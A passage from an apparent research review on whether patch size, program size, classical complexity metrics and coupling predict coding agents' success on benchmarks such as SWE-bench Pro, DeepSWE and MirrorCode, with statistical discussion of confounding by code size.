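Only three tasks had estimates above four hours. The averages rise steadily, but they relate patch size to a guess at how long a human would take, not to whether agents succeed. The guesses may also be inaccurate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had engineers fix six of the issues. Four of these were estimated to take under 15 minutes and took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that six issues are too few for strong conclusions and that the engineers may not have known the projects.

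An average can also hide wide variation between tasks. Mehtiyev and Assunção found no significant difference in patch size between the small tasks that no agent solved and those that every agent solved. Among small patches, line count is therefore almost useless for predicting which tasks agents will fail. About nine in ten tasks on SWE-bench Verified fall into the two shorter time bands, so the benchmark provides little evidence about large patches.

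Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) noted in *SWE-Bench Pro* that 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines. To build a benchmark with larger changes, they left out changes of ten lines or fewer and collected 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with reference patches that average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The table above implies an average of about 13 lines for SWE-bench Verified, so the new patches are about eight times as long, if the two counts follow similar rules.

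At release, the best model in the paper's main analysis, GPT-5, solved 25.9% of the 731 public tasks, while leading models solved over 70% of SWE-bench Verified. Other results in the paper make it doubtful that the longer patches explain the lower scores.

One problem is that the analysis limited each attempt to 50 turns and $2. A long patch probably takes more turns to write, so a tight budget would make large tasks look harder than they are. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard also reports runs with no cost limit and up to 250 turns, in which GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 17.6% to 42.7%. For Sonnet 4, most of the failures that a larger budget could prevent were unrelated to whether the model could produce the code.

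The task description matters at least as much. SWE-bench Pro normally gives agents a list of requirements and the names used in the tests. When Deng and colleagues withheld these, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%, although the reference patches were the same. They attribute the fall to valid solutions failing the tests because they used different names. Results also varied by repository. Every model scored below 10% on some repositories, while certain models scored above 50% on others.

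Within the benchmark, success falls as patches get longer, as Scale Labs also reports. This is better evidence than a comparison between benchmarks, because the scaffold and the grading stay the same. But only 20 to 30 tasks have patches above 500 lines. With 25 tasks and a true pass rate of 20%, the standard error is 8 percentage points. The comparison also does not separate the effect of patch length from that of the repository, and projects with long patches may be hard for other reasons.

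Scores have since risen a great deal, although the patches are no shorter. In Scale's own runs, Muse Spark 1.1 leads with 61.5%, followed by GPT-5.4 with 59.1%, a difference within the margin of error. Developers report higher figures from their own runs. Morph (2026), an AI vendor that tracks these scores, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 89.9% in November 2026. That number is hard to interpret because OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about two thirds of the broken ones to reach it. Still, most agents could not manage a patch of a hundred lines under the 2025 limits, and the best agents now do so routinely. A threshold based on patch size would have to account for the agents used to calibrate it.

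Solutions in DeepSWE, the benchmark of long tasks written from scratch, need about 5.5 times as many lines as those in SWE-bench Pro, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. That would be roughly 590 lines on average. GPT-5.5 solved 70% of the DeepSWE tasks and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 58%. Opus 4.8 solves 69.2% of SWE-bench Pro in the developer-reported scores that Morph lists, so its score is only about 11 points lower on DeepSWE, even though the solutions are more than five times as long.

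The drop may be somewhat larger, because the audit by Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5% of passing runs on DeepSWE and 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro. If those rates held for Opus 4.8, its corrected scores would be about 33% on DeepSWE and 49% on SWE-bench Pro, a gap of 16 points. This adjustment is rough because the audit covered a different mix of agents. With or without it, the success rate falls much more slowly than patch size grows.

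Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, made the tasks larger in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Reference solutions change 89% more lines than in version 1.1 of the benchmark, and the codebases are 25% larger. Every model for which Cognition compares the two versions scored lower on the new one, but the drops varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, whereas SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Cognition also made the grading stricter and added new kinds of task, such as security patches, so it is unclear how much of either drop comes from size. But the models were within eight points of each other on the old version and more than twenty points apart on the new one. The changes therefore raised the difficulty more for some agents than for others, which is inconsistent with a single difficulty scale.

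### Program size: MirrorCode

An agent that repairs an existing project can rely on the structure other people gave it. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, tests agents without that help. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes it as a way to find the largest software project that AI can complete on its own. The benchmark has 25 target programs, grouped as small, medium and large, which include Unix utilities, interpreters, and tools for bioinformatics and cryptography.

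The agent receives a program's documentation, some example test inputs and a copy of the program that it can run on any input but not read. Without internet access, it must work out what the program does, design a structure and write its own version. The evaluators then copy the agent's code to a separate environment without the original program and run hundreds or thousands of tests. On average, the agent has not seen 34% of these tests, so it can't pass by storing a table of known answers. The output must match the original program's exactly, and Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

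This design avoids some of the problems with patch benchmarks. The original program defines the correct behaviour, so a vague issue description cannot cause a failure. The budgets are also generous. One of the largest tasks ran for 19 days and cost $2,600.

Size predicts success well for small and large programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that all the tested models reliably rebuilt small programs such as `uuid`, and none solved any of the large tasks. Overall, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. If the models hardly differ on small and large programs, most of the 24-point gap between first and third place must come from the medium ones, where an evaluator cannot predict from the size group alone whether a particular agent will succeed.

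Opus 4.7 reimplemented gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with over 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions failed only one of the 2,001 tests, on an obscure command for handling dates. Epoch regards this as a near-perfect reimplementation, but the task does not count as solved under the benchmark's rule.

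That one test shows how the scoring rule can make large programs harder even if no part of them is difficult. Suppose a program has *n* separate behaviours and an agent reproduces each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the whole program is right is

P(solved) = pⁿ

If an agent gets each behaviour right with an independent probability of 0.999, it solves a program with 100 behaviours 90% of the time, but a program with 2,000 behaviours only 14% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and agents can find many of them by running the original program. But the pattern fits the results, since models that fail a MirrorCode task typically pass at least 90% of its tests. If a task counted as solved when 95% of its tests passed, the measured effect of program size would probably be much smaller.

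Some failures on large programs may come from a few remaining errors, and others from an inability to organise so much code. A pass rate does not distinguish between the two. The difference matters for a capability threshold, because a person could fix one faulty date command in an afternoon, and the agent would still have done nearly all the work.

Memorisation may also have affected the results, because the targets are open-source programs that models may have seen in training. Epoch AI screened for this and found that agents rebuilt several programs for which there was no sign of memorisation and failed on some for which there was. Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain most of the results, though it may have helped with some.

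### Where the measure breaks

The rename task's patch is 40 times as large as the race-condition task's. The expert spends 10 seconds per changed line on the rename and 2 hours per changed line on the race condition, which is 720 times as long. An evaluator going by the averages for SWE-bench Verified would expect the 3-line race-condition fix to take under 15 minutes and the 120-line rename to take hours, but the fix takes the expert 6 hours and the rename takes 20 minutes.

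The rename task's 120 altered lines all follow from one decision, and an agent could make most of them with a single search-and-replace command. Counting identical replacements once would correct for this and bring the task's size close to 1 line. The same correction might shrink the 680,000-line migration considerably, if much of it consisted of repeated edits. The migration is 42 times as long as gotree, but the agent doing it had the old code to work from, so the line counts are not enough to tell which task was harder.

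No similar correction works for the race-condition task. A patch records the difference between the code before and after, and the expert's six hours of experiments left no trace in either version. Nagappan and Ball had a milder version of this problem because their data showed only the net change when a developer edited a file many times before saving it to the shared history. To see the work behind a 3-line fix, an evaluator would need a record of the investigation, such as the commands that an agent ran. That record would show how a particular solver went about the task, so it would measure difficulty rather than complexity.

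Even where patch size would be informative, new work has no reference patch to measure. An expert could estimate the length in advance, but the estimate would add its own error, and one correct solution can be several times as long as another. The agent's own patch doesn't solve the problem, because it exists only after the attempt, and a developer could train a model to write more or less compactly without changing what it can do. Program size has the same limitation, since MirrorCode's organisers know how long gotree is because its authors had already finished it.

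Repository size is known from the start, but it seems to help little in predicting success. When Ge and colleagues predicted success on SWE-bench Verified from graded properties of the issue text, adding graded properties of the repository, including its size, raised the AUC by only 0.011.

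## Cyclomatic complexity, Halstead volume and cognitive complexity

A line count gives the same weight to a line that adds two numbers and a line that opens a loop inside another loop. Software engineers designed three older measures to account for such differences, with human readers in mind. Cyclomatic complexity is based on the number of decisions in a piece of code, Halstead volume on its symbols, and cognitive complexity on the depth of its nesting.

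### The measures on one function

This Python function checks whether two numbers in a list add up to a target (it may use the same number twice).

```python
def has_pair(numbers, target):
    for a in numbers:
        for b in numbers:
            if a + b == target:
                return True
    return False
```

Cyclomatic complexity comes from McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, who wanted something better than company rules that capped modules at 50 lines or two pages. A 50-line program that consists of 25 IF statements in a row can have 2²⁵ paths through it, about 33.5 million. A program with a loop may have infinitely many. McCabe therefore counted only independent paths, a basic set from which combinations produce all the others. The calculation treats the program as a graph, in which each node is a block of code and each edge is a possible step from one block to the next:

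V(G) = e − n + 2p

Here e is the number of edges, n the number of nodes and p the number of separate routines. The example has six nodes (the two loop tests, the comparison, the two returns and a shared exit) and eight edges, so V(G) = 8 − 6 + 2 = 4. Counting the conditions and adding one gives the same answer. The program with 25 IFs scores 26, and code without any conditions scores 1 however long it is. McCabe suggested a limit of 10 per module, which he called "reasonable, but not magical", with an exception for long lists of cases.

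Maurice Halstead's measures, from 1977, ignore control flow and count symbols. Operators are symbols that do something, such as `+` or `return`, and operands are the names and values they act on. Volume is

V = N log₂ η

where N is the total number of symbols and η the number of different ones. If we leave out the header line and treat `for … in` as one operator, the example has 7 operators (5 different) and 9 operands (6 different). Then N = 16, η = 11 and V = 16 × 3.46, or about 55. This is roughly the number of bits needed to write the function down, so volume is close to being another measure of length. Halstead's difficulty measure is less tied to length. It multiplies half the number of different operators by the average number of times each operand appears, which gives 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75 here.

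Cognitive complexity is the newest of the three. Campbell (2021) defines it in *Cognitive Complexity*, a white paper for the software company SonarSource. The measure adds one point for each break in the top-to-bottom flow of the code, and another for each level of nesting around that break. In the example, the outer loop adds 1, the inner loop 2 and the `if` 3, for a total of 6. The early return adds nothing, because Campbell thinks early returns often make code clearer. Three `if` statements in a row would also have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but a cognitive complexity of only 3. A switch statement with three cases and a default has a cyclomatic complexity of 4 and a cognitive complexity of 1.

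### Is cyclomatic complexity just length?

Shepperd (1988), in *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric*, argued that McCabe's measure had a weak theoretical basis. Every decision counts the same, whether it stands alone or sits inside four others. Of 26 well-known rules for writing clear programs, only two reliably lower the score. Dividing a program into smaller routines raises the total score, because each extra routine adds one. If a programmer splits a routine that scores 12 into four routines without removing any duplicate code, the four together score 15.

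Shepperd also objected that early supporters had often validated the measure by appealing to intuition. Intuition can validate the measure only if it is a reliable guide to complexity, and in that case nobody needs the measure. The objection applies equally to cognitive complexity, whose rules Campbell presents as a way of turning programmers' intuitions into numbers.

In the empirical studies that Shepperd collected, cyclomatic complexity was an erratic predictor of errors, effort and programmers' ability to recall code. The main exception was a study of 165 Unix procedures, which found a strong correlation with errors but seems to have left out all the procedures that had no errors. The clearest result across the studies was that cyclomatic complexity was strongly related to lines of code, which was often the better predictor. Shepperd concluded that for a large class of software, cyclomatic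 complexity is "no more than a proxy for" lines of code.

Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC*, compared cyclomatic complexity with source lines of code in 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. They found only a moderate linear correlation, because cyclomatic complexity varies more as functions get longer. A 200-line function may be a plain list of assignments, or it may contain many branches. Yet most of the 33 earlier papers they reviewed had reported that one measure explained more than half of the variance in the other, and several had reported 90% or more.

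Aggregation probably explains part of the difference. Many of the earlier papers added up the complexity of all the functions in a file or program and compared the total with the total length. Both totals grow with the number of functions, and this produces a correlation even if there is none between the length and complexity of individual functions. Suppose that the two are completely unrelated, that each has a standard deviation equal to its mean, and that the number of functions per file has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between file totals is then

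Var(k) / (Var(k) + mean(k)) = 100 / (100 + 10) = 0.91

where k is the number of functions in a file. Landman and colleagues found that the correlation did indeed rise when they added up their own data by file.

Averaging within groups can have a similar effect, because it removes the variation between individual items. Landman and colleagues describe a 1984 study of 517 Fortran code segments that found no correlation between length and complexity. But when the researchers sorted the segments into five groups by size and averaged the complexity in each, length explained 94% of the variance across the five averages.

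So Shepperd's conclusion holds for whole files and programs, but is too strong for single functions. Even for functions, cyclomatic complexity may not be a good measure of difficulty, because the part of the score that length cannot explain may be unrelated to how hard the code is to work with.

### What human readers cope with

The Linux kernel is a good place to look for an upper limit on the complexity programmers can manage. *High-MCC Functions in the Linux Kernel* (Jbara, Matan and Feitelson) examined a 2011 version in which 802 functions had a cyclomatic complexity of 50 or more, at least five times McCabe's limit. The top 100 ranged from 112 to 587. Most of their conditions came from `if` statements and cases in switch statements, and loops were rare. Many of the functions were long but regular, and each call ran only a small part of the code.

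They also followed all 369 functions that had ever reached a score of 100. The score never changed in about a third of them but changed considerably in others, so developers could evidently work on code considered unmanageable under the usual limits. In about 5% the score changed drastically, which Jbara and colleagues interpret as deliberate work to reduce complexity. They did not time the developers or count their mistakes, so the work may still have been slow and error-prone.

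Among the top 100 functions, the rank correlation between cyclomatic complexity and lines of code was only 0.34 to 0.40. This partly reflects the choice of functions, since a sample restricted to extreme scores usually shows weaker correlations. The correlation between cyclomatic complexity and average nesting was close to zero. Cognitive complexity also counts nesting, so it could rank these functions very differently from cyclomatic complexity.

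There is some support for preferring cognitive complexity to the older measures. Chuniversiteit's *An empirical validation of cognitive complexity* summarizes research on how well people, rather than language models, understand code. It describes the older measures as inadequate and says that cognitive complexity "seems to work reasonably well".

### Language models on single functions

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare these measures with language models' results. They use single functions or short programs, and few control for length.

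*Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (Sharifloo, Heydari et al., 2025) tested six models on 865 function-writing tasks from four benchmarks and measured the complexity of the reference solutions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, the best single measures explained up to 32% of the variance in failures. These included both cyclomatic complexity and length, and the study did not separate their effects. On the other three benchmarks, no measure had a statistically significant relationship with failure. Two of these had few failures to explain, since every model solved 113 of the 164 tasks in HumanEval and 318 of the 378 in MBPP.

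The fourth benchmark, BigCodeBench-Hard, is stronger evidence against using cyclomatic complexity to measure task difficulty. Its solutions have an average cyclomatic complexity of 4.66, about half LiveCodeBench's average of 9. Yet models failed 68% to 77% of its tasks, compared with 31% to 63% on LiveCodeBench. Sharifloo and colleagues blame many of these failures on vague prompts combined with overly specific tests.

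Complexity seems to matter more when a model has to work out what existing code does. *Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) tested whether two older models could predict the output of 300 Python functions, sorted into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 was right on 94% of the functions in the low band and 53% in the high band. A small version of CodeLlama was right on 87% and 47%.

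The source of the functions is a possible confounder, because all 72 functions in the high band came from two harder collections, LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard. Those two also supplied 22 functions in the medium band, and subtracting the published counts gives the models' accuracy on them:

| Model | Medium band, three easier collections (98 functions) | Medium band, two harder collections (22) | High band, two harder collections (72) |
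|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 81% | 77% | 53% |
| CodeLlama | 73% | 50% | 47% |

DeepSeek-Coder-V2's results vary little with the source and a lot with the complexity band, while CodeLlama's show the opposite pattern. The middle column covers only 22 functions, so each of its figures has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, which is too large to tell which pattern is typical.

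Length is a second possible confounder. Esfahani and colleagues did not control for lines of code, but they fit a regression that included Halstead volume, which is nearly a length measure. For DeepSeek-Coder-V2, each additional point of cyclomatic complexity multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.66, holding volume, nesting and the number of branches constant. This suggests that complexity has some effect beyond length, though the regression did not control for the source of the functions.

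Two studies of formal specification report a similar pattern, but neither appears to control for size. In *Can Large Language Models Model Programs Formally?* (2026), models translated Python programs into TLA+, a language for describing how systems behave, and succeeded less often as cyclomatic complexity rose. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), models wrote conditions that a function's output must satisfy. Failures were more common when the code implementing the conditions had a cyclomatic complexity above 5, but there were also many failures on certain tasks below that level.

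Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Complexity Through the Lens of Large Language Models*, controlled for length. They tested DeepSeek-V3 on repairing 271 programs, translating 535 programs from Python to C, and predicting the output of 162 functions. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the model's success. A dash means the correlation was not statistically significant.

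| Measure | Repair | Translation | Output prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclomatic complexity | – | – | −0.78 |
| Cyclomatic complexity, length controlled | – | −0.73 | −0.67 |
| Halstead difficulty | −0.97 | −0.90 | – |
| Halstead difficulty, length controlled | −0.93 | −0.70 | – |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the classical measures have no consistent relationship with performance after controlling for length. The relationship is inconsistent rather than absent, since four of the six length-controlled correlations in the table are significant and fairly large. Cognitive complexity did worse, as its only significant correlation disappeared after controlling for length.

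All of these figures need caution, because Xie and colleagues sorted the programs into about ten groups and correlated the groups' typical values. As in the Fortran study, this can make a weak relationship between individual programs look very strong. With only about ten data points, a length-controlled correlation also has to reach roughly 0.67 to be statistically significant, so a dash in the table could stand for a correlation of 0.6.

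Xie and colleagues' own measure, LM-CC, splits a program where a block ends or where a language model becomes very uncertain about the next symbol, then scores how deeply the pieces are nested and how much they branch. With length controlled, LM-CC correlated with success at −0.92 to −0.97. These correlations have the same grouping problem, and they chose the components of LM-CC by checking which candidates tracked performance on the same kinds of task. In a second, more convincing experiment, rewriting programs to lower their LM-CC without changing what they do improved the model's performance by up to 20.9%. Establishing construct validity requires this kind of evidence, although a rewrite may also change other things that help a model.

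Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, avoided the grouping problem by predicting individual successes. Models judged whether a given output was correct for a short Python program and its input. For each model, a separate classifier used about 300 features, including cyclomatic complexity, to predict which judgements would be right, so differences in ability between models could not inflate the results. The average AUC was 0.55 with all the features and 0.63 with a small selection of them. The features most often selected were related to length.

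A small language model that read the program, input and output directly reached an AUC of 0.86, though it may have done so partly by working out the right answer. The gap still suggests that much of what makes these items hard for a model is predictable, and that the classical measures miss most of it.

Twist, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the complexity of training code affects how well a model reasons afterwards in *Not All Code Is Equal*. They trained six models on sets of 8,087 code samples. Five sets each covered one level of complexity, and a control set mixed all the levels. In 83% of experiments, training on a single level gave better results than training on the mixture. The same rate would be expected if complexity made no difference, because the control was one of six sets and would fail to come first in five experiments out of six. The tests covered mathematics and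 general reasoning, so even a real effect would not show that complex code is harder for an agent to change.

### From functions to repositories

An agent in a repository can avoid some of the difficulty that these studies measure. A model predicting a function's output must trace the code without running it, whereas an agent can run the function. But the agent also has to work out for itself which function matters.

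None of the three measures captures that problem. The rename task leaves all three scores for the code unchanged. The race-condition fix takes the expert far longer, but it might also leave them unchanged if it only moves a statement to a safer place.

The complexity of the faulty function is not much more informative. Each measure is calculated for one routine at a time, while a race condition depends on the order in which two processes take their steps. If two processes each have ten steps and no branches, each has a cyclomatic complexity of 1, but their steps can interleave in 184,756 orders.

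To score the faulty function, an evaluator also has to know which one it is, and finding it is most of the work in the race-condition task. Until someone finds the fault, the evaluator can only use a total or an average for the repository. Landman and colleagues cite a study in which the total cyclomatic complexity of whole systems had a correlation of nearly 1 with their lines of code. A repository total therefore adds almost no information beyond repository size, which itself did little to improve predictions of agents' success.

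The measures are more promising for tasks that name the function to be changed. Even for these tasks, an evaluator should score the existing code rather than a solution, because solutions to the same task vary. In *Benchmarking the Titans* (Ghalandarian, Bazargani and Taromirad, 2026), four older models wrote the same 85 functions in C#. The complexity of their solutions correlated between models at 0.63 to 0.69, so the task accounted for much of the complexity. But the average cyclomatic complexity was 5.16 for GPT-4's solutions and 2.47 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, although both models passed over 96% of the tests on average.

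Developers can also lower a score without making the work easier. Shepperd describes the common practice of replacing a chain of conditions with a lookup table, which greatly reduces cyclomatic complexity but leaves just as many cases to test. Campbell explains in *Cognitive Complexity, Because Testability != Understandability* that SonarSource expected programmers to respond to its cognitive complexity measure, and chose the rules so that they would lower their scores by writing clearer code. That is sensible for a tool that helps programmers tidy their work, but it would be a weakness in a capability threshold, because a developer could reduce the measured complexity of an agent's tasks by tidying the code beforehand.

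## Coupling between modules and the effect of size

Cyclomatic complexity and similar measures miss the connections between routines. Coupling describes those connections as the degree to which one module uses or is used by others. In most of the research, the module is a class, which groups data with the functions (methods) that work on it. Someone who changes a class may need to understand the classes it relies on, and may break the classes that rely on it. Coupling could therefore explain why some short changes are hard. But longer classes tend to have more coupling, and researchers have argued since 1999 about whether coupling predicts anything that length does not.

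### Counting coupling

Suppose the program behind an online shop has four classes that call each other's methods.

| Class | Calls it makes | Fan-out | Fan-in | CBO | Import coupling | Export coupling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Checkout` | `Invoice` 2, `Customer` 1, `Logger` 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| `Invoice` | `Customer` 2, `Logger` 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `Customer` | `Invoice` 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
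| `Logger` | none | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Fan-out is the number of other classes that a class uses, and fan-in is the number of other classes that use it. A class's coupling between objects (CBO) is the number of other classes that it uses or that use it, with each counted once. `Invoice` and `Customer` use each other, so `Invoice` has a CBO of 3 although its fan-in and fan-out add up to 4.

Import and export coupling count separate uses instead of classes. The table includes only method calls, but *A Validation of Object-Oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) describes 18 variants. Some count the methods that take another class as a parameter, and some count only links to ancestors, the classes from which a class inherits code.

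`Checkout` and `Invoice` have the same CBO, but a mistake in `Invoice` could break two other classes, while no class calls `Checkout`. For an agent's task, fan-in roughly indicates how much other code a change could break, and fan-out roughly indicates how much surrounding code the agent may have to understand.

### Why coupling might make a change hard

*The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) collects evidence that scattered functionality is hard for people to follow. In one organisation, the same staff built one system in C and another in C++, which is object-oriented. Corrections to the C++ system took more than twice as long, and the developers found its faults much harder to trace because a failure could show up far from its cause. In another set of experiments, people changed equivalent Java programs that had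 different depths of inheritance. The number of methods they had to trace for the task explained how long they took, while the depth of inheritance did not.

The Java result suggests that difficulty depends on the connections a solver must follow for a particular task, which a class's total coupling indicates only roughly. In the rename task, the class that holds the option might have a fan-in of 30, but the solver doesn't need to trace how those 30 files use it. In the race-condition task, the two processes might share data through a database without either class referring to the other, so CBO would not count the one connection the solver needs to follow.

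### How size can produce a false link

El Emam and colleagues illustrate the problem of size with 220 imaginary classes. The table shows how many of them are faulty.

| Classes | High coupling | Low coupling |
|---|---|---|
| All | 91 of 110 | 19 of 110 |
| Large only | 90 of 99 | 10 of 11 |
| Small only | 1 of 11 | 9 of 99 |

Coupling has no link with faults once we compare classes of similar size. At both levels of coupling, 91% of large classes and 9% of small classes are faulty, so the odds ratio within each size group is 1. When the two groups are pooled, however, highly coupled classes seem far more likely to be faulty. The odds of a fault (faulty classes divided by sound ones) are then 91/19 with high coupling and 19/91 with low coupling, which gives an odds ratio of 22.9.

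Partial correlation makes a similar adjustment without dividing classes into groups. It is the correlation between a metric m and faults f that remains after removing what a straight-line relationship with size s can explain:

r(m,f | s) = (r_mf − r_ms · r_sf) / √((1 − r_ms²)(1 − r_sf²))

Suppose the metric correlates with faults at 0.5, size correlates with faults at 0.6, and the metric correlates with size at 0.8. The partial correlation between the metric and faults, controlling for size, has a numerator of 0.5 − 0.48 = 0.02 and a denominator of 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It is therefore about 0.04, so the metric adds almost nothing to what size already predicts. If the metric's correlation with size were 0.46 instead, the partial correlation would be 0.32.

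*Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) calls this test "the gold standard for metric validation" and applies it to the logarithm of the line count, because a few very long files would otherwise dominate. When a metric closely follows size, a small change in its correlation with faults can change the result a lot. In the first example, raising that correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise the partial correlation from 0.04 to 0.25.

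### Two telecommunications systems

El Emam and colleagues examined 174 classes from a C++ telecommunications framework. Users' reports of failures had led to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. For each metric, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which uses the same function σ as the Rasch model:

P(faulty) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · metric + b₂ · size)

The analysis was run first without the size term and then with it. Without it, four metrics had a clear link with faults. The table gives the factor by which the odds of a fault change when a metric rises by one standard deviation.

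| Metric | Correlation with size | Odds ratio, size ignored | Odds ratio, size controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Response for a class (its own methods plus those they call) | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Weighted methods (total cyclomatic complexity) | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

After the adjustment, none of the metrics had a statistically significant link with faults. The result was the same when El Emam and colleagues also controlled for which programmer had written each class. They concluded that earlier validation studies, almost none of which had controlled for size, might have shown only that large classes have more faults.

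The study is weaker evidence that coupling has no effect. The published figures for CBO imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.5 after adjusting for size, which includes the original odds ratio of 1.39. The interval for response for a class, which is harder to separate from size, is about 0.3 to 1.8. El Emam and colleagues wrote that the study did not settle the question. When they reanalysed another group's data on 32 C++ classes and controlled for size, several design measures, such as how often a class reads data, were still associated with defects.

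The group's related study covered 85 classes from a different C++ telecommunications system, 31 of them faulty. Eight of its 24 metrics had too few non-zero values to test, which left 16. The abstract lists four metrics as related to faults after controlling for size, but the results table has five with p-values below 0.05, all of which measure coupling. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 16 tests, but CBO's p-value was below 0.0001, and an increase of one standard deviation in CBO multiplied the odds of a fault by 5.5.

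El Emam and colleagues dropped three of the five, which were export measures that added nothing to the others, and kept CBO and a count of how often a class's methods take an ancestor class as a parameter. A model with size and CBO distinguished faulty classes from sound ones with an AUC of 0.79, and adding the ancestor count raised it to 0.813. The comparison includes no AUC for size alone, so it doesn't show how much of the 0.79 comes from coupling. But CBO greatly improved the model's fit, and size was no longer significant in the final model.

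The published coefficients imply that CBO varied much less in the 174-class system, where its standard deviation was only about 1.2, than in the 85-class system, where it was 9.2. An effect of coupling would therefore be hard to detect in the 174-class system. In the 85-class system, each additional coupled class multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.20, with size held constant. The data from the 174-class system are compatible with any factor from about 0.74 to 1.41, so the two results do not contradict each other.

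### Confounder or mediator

Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected to controlling for size at all. A confounder has to come causally before the factor under study, but many object-oriented properties are measurable at least as early as size. For example, a designer can decide which classes will use each other before anyone writes code. Evanco also argued that adding size to a model of defects can make it internally inconsistent.

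If size is a confounder, it influences both coupling and faults, and coupling may have no effect of its own. If size is a mediator, coupling leads to faults through size, because connecting a class to more classes takes more code, and more code contains more faults. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) raises the related difficulty that it makes little sense to ask what would happen if coupling rose while the number of lines stayed fixed, because adding coupling usually means adding lines.

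The correlations are consistent with both accounts. With all three variables on a common scale, a regression using the earlier figures of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 divides the 0.5 link between coupling and faults into 0.44 that goes through size and 0.06 that does not. The 0.44 is spurious if size is a confounder, but it is a real effect of coupling if size is a mediator, and controlling for size would then hide it.

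Evanco is right that a statistical adjustment needs a causal justification, but the order in which people can measure two properties does not show which one causes the other. A class's job may determine both its size and its coupling, since a class that does a lot needs more lines and more connections to other classes. Size would then be a proxy for a common cause, and controlling for it would be reasonable.

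An evaluator who only wants to predict agents' failures can test whether coupling improves a prediction that already uses size, without knowing why coupling and size go together. The causal question matters to a developer who wants to reduce coupling so that agents fail less.

### Whether coupling adds anything to size

Zhou, Leung and Xu (2009), in *Examining the Potentially Confounding Effect of Class Size*, tested how well coupling, cohesion and inheritance metrics predicted which classes of the programming environment Eclipse would change. They used three measures of size, two of which are available during high-level design, so the objection about timing has less force against this study. Whichever measure they used, ignoring size generally exaggerated the links between the metrics and change. For many metrics, controlling for size removed the link or reversed its direction.

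Two later studies also supported the sceptics, according to *Does class size matter?* (Tahir, Bennin and colleagues, 2021). In 2014, Zhou and others examined six open-source systems and found that size mediated the links between object-oriented metrics and faults. In 2017, Gil and Lalouche found that metrics may lose their predictive power once size is controlled for. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) sums up this view by calling size "The One Metric to rule them all", since other metrics appear to be effective only to the extent that they correlate with it.

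Tahir and colleagues tested the claim on 23 Java systems with about 2.5 million lines of code. They split each metric's link with defects into a direct part and a part that goes through size, and estimated the uncertainty by resampling the classes 5,000 times. The table shows their results for Mylyn, an Eclipse project, as the change in the expected number of defects per extra unit of the metric.

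| Metric | Total link | Through size | Direct | Direct part significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | 0.0064 | 0.0050 | 0.0014 | Yes |
| Fan-out | 0.0157 | 0.0085 | 0.0072 | Yes |
| Weighted methods | 0.0037 | 0.0043 | −0.0005 | No |
| Response for a class | 0.0017 | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | No |

They report that size mediated the link between CBO and the number of defects in 13 of the 23 systems, more than for any other metric, and they describe CBO as the metric most vulnerable to the effect of size. However, they counted a metric as mediated only if the total link, the part through size and the direct part were all significant. Weighted methods in Mylyn, for example, does not count as mediated because size explains its entire link with defects. In the 13 systems, CBO kept a link with defects that size did not explain, which suggests nearly the opposite of their description.

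Read this way, the study is moderately good evidence that coupling often has a link to defects that size doesn't explain. Fan-out also kept a direct link under the same rule in 10 systems, but in only 5 when the outcome was whether a class had any defect. The results vary too much between systems to generalize, and only one of the industrial systems was among the 13.

*Revisiting the Debate* (Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favourable conclusion from about 730,000 Java methods in 47 projects. It used seven metrics, including fan-out, to predict how much each method would later change, and the metrics still helped when the regressions included size. With so many methods, though, a regression can detect contributions that are too small to be useful.

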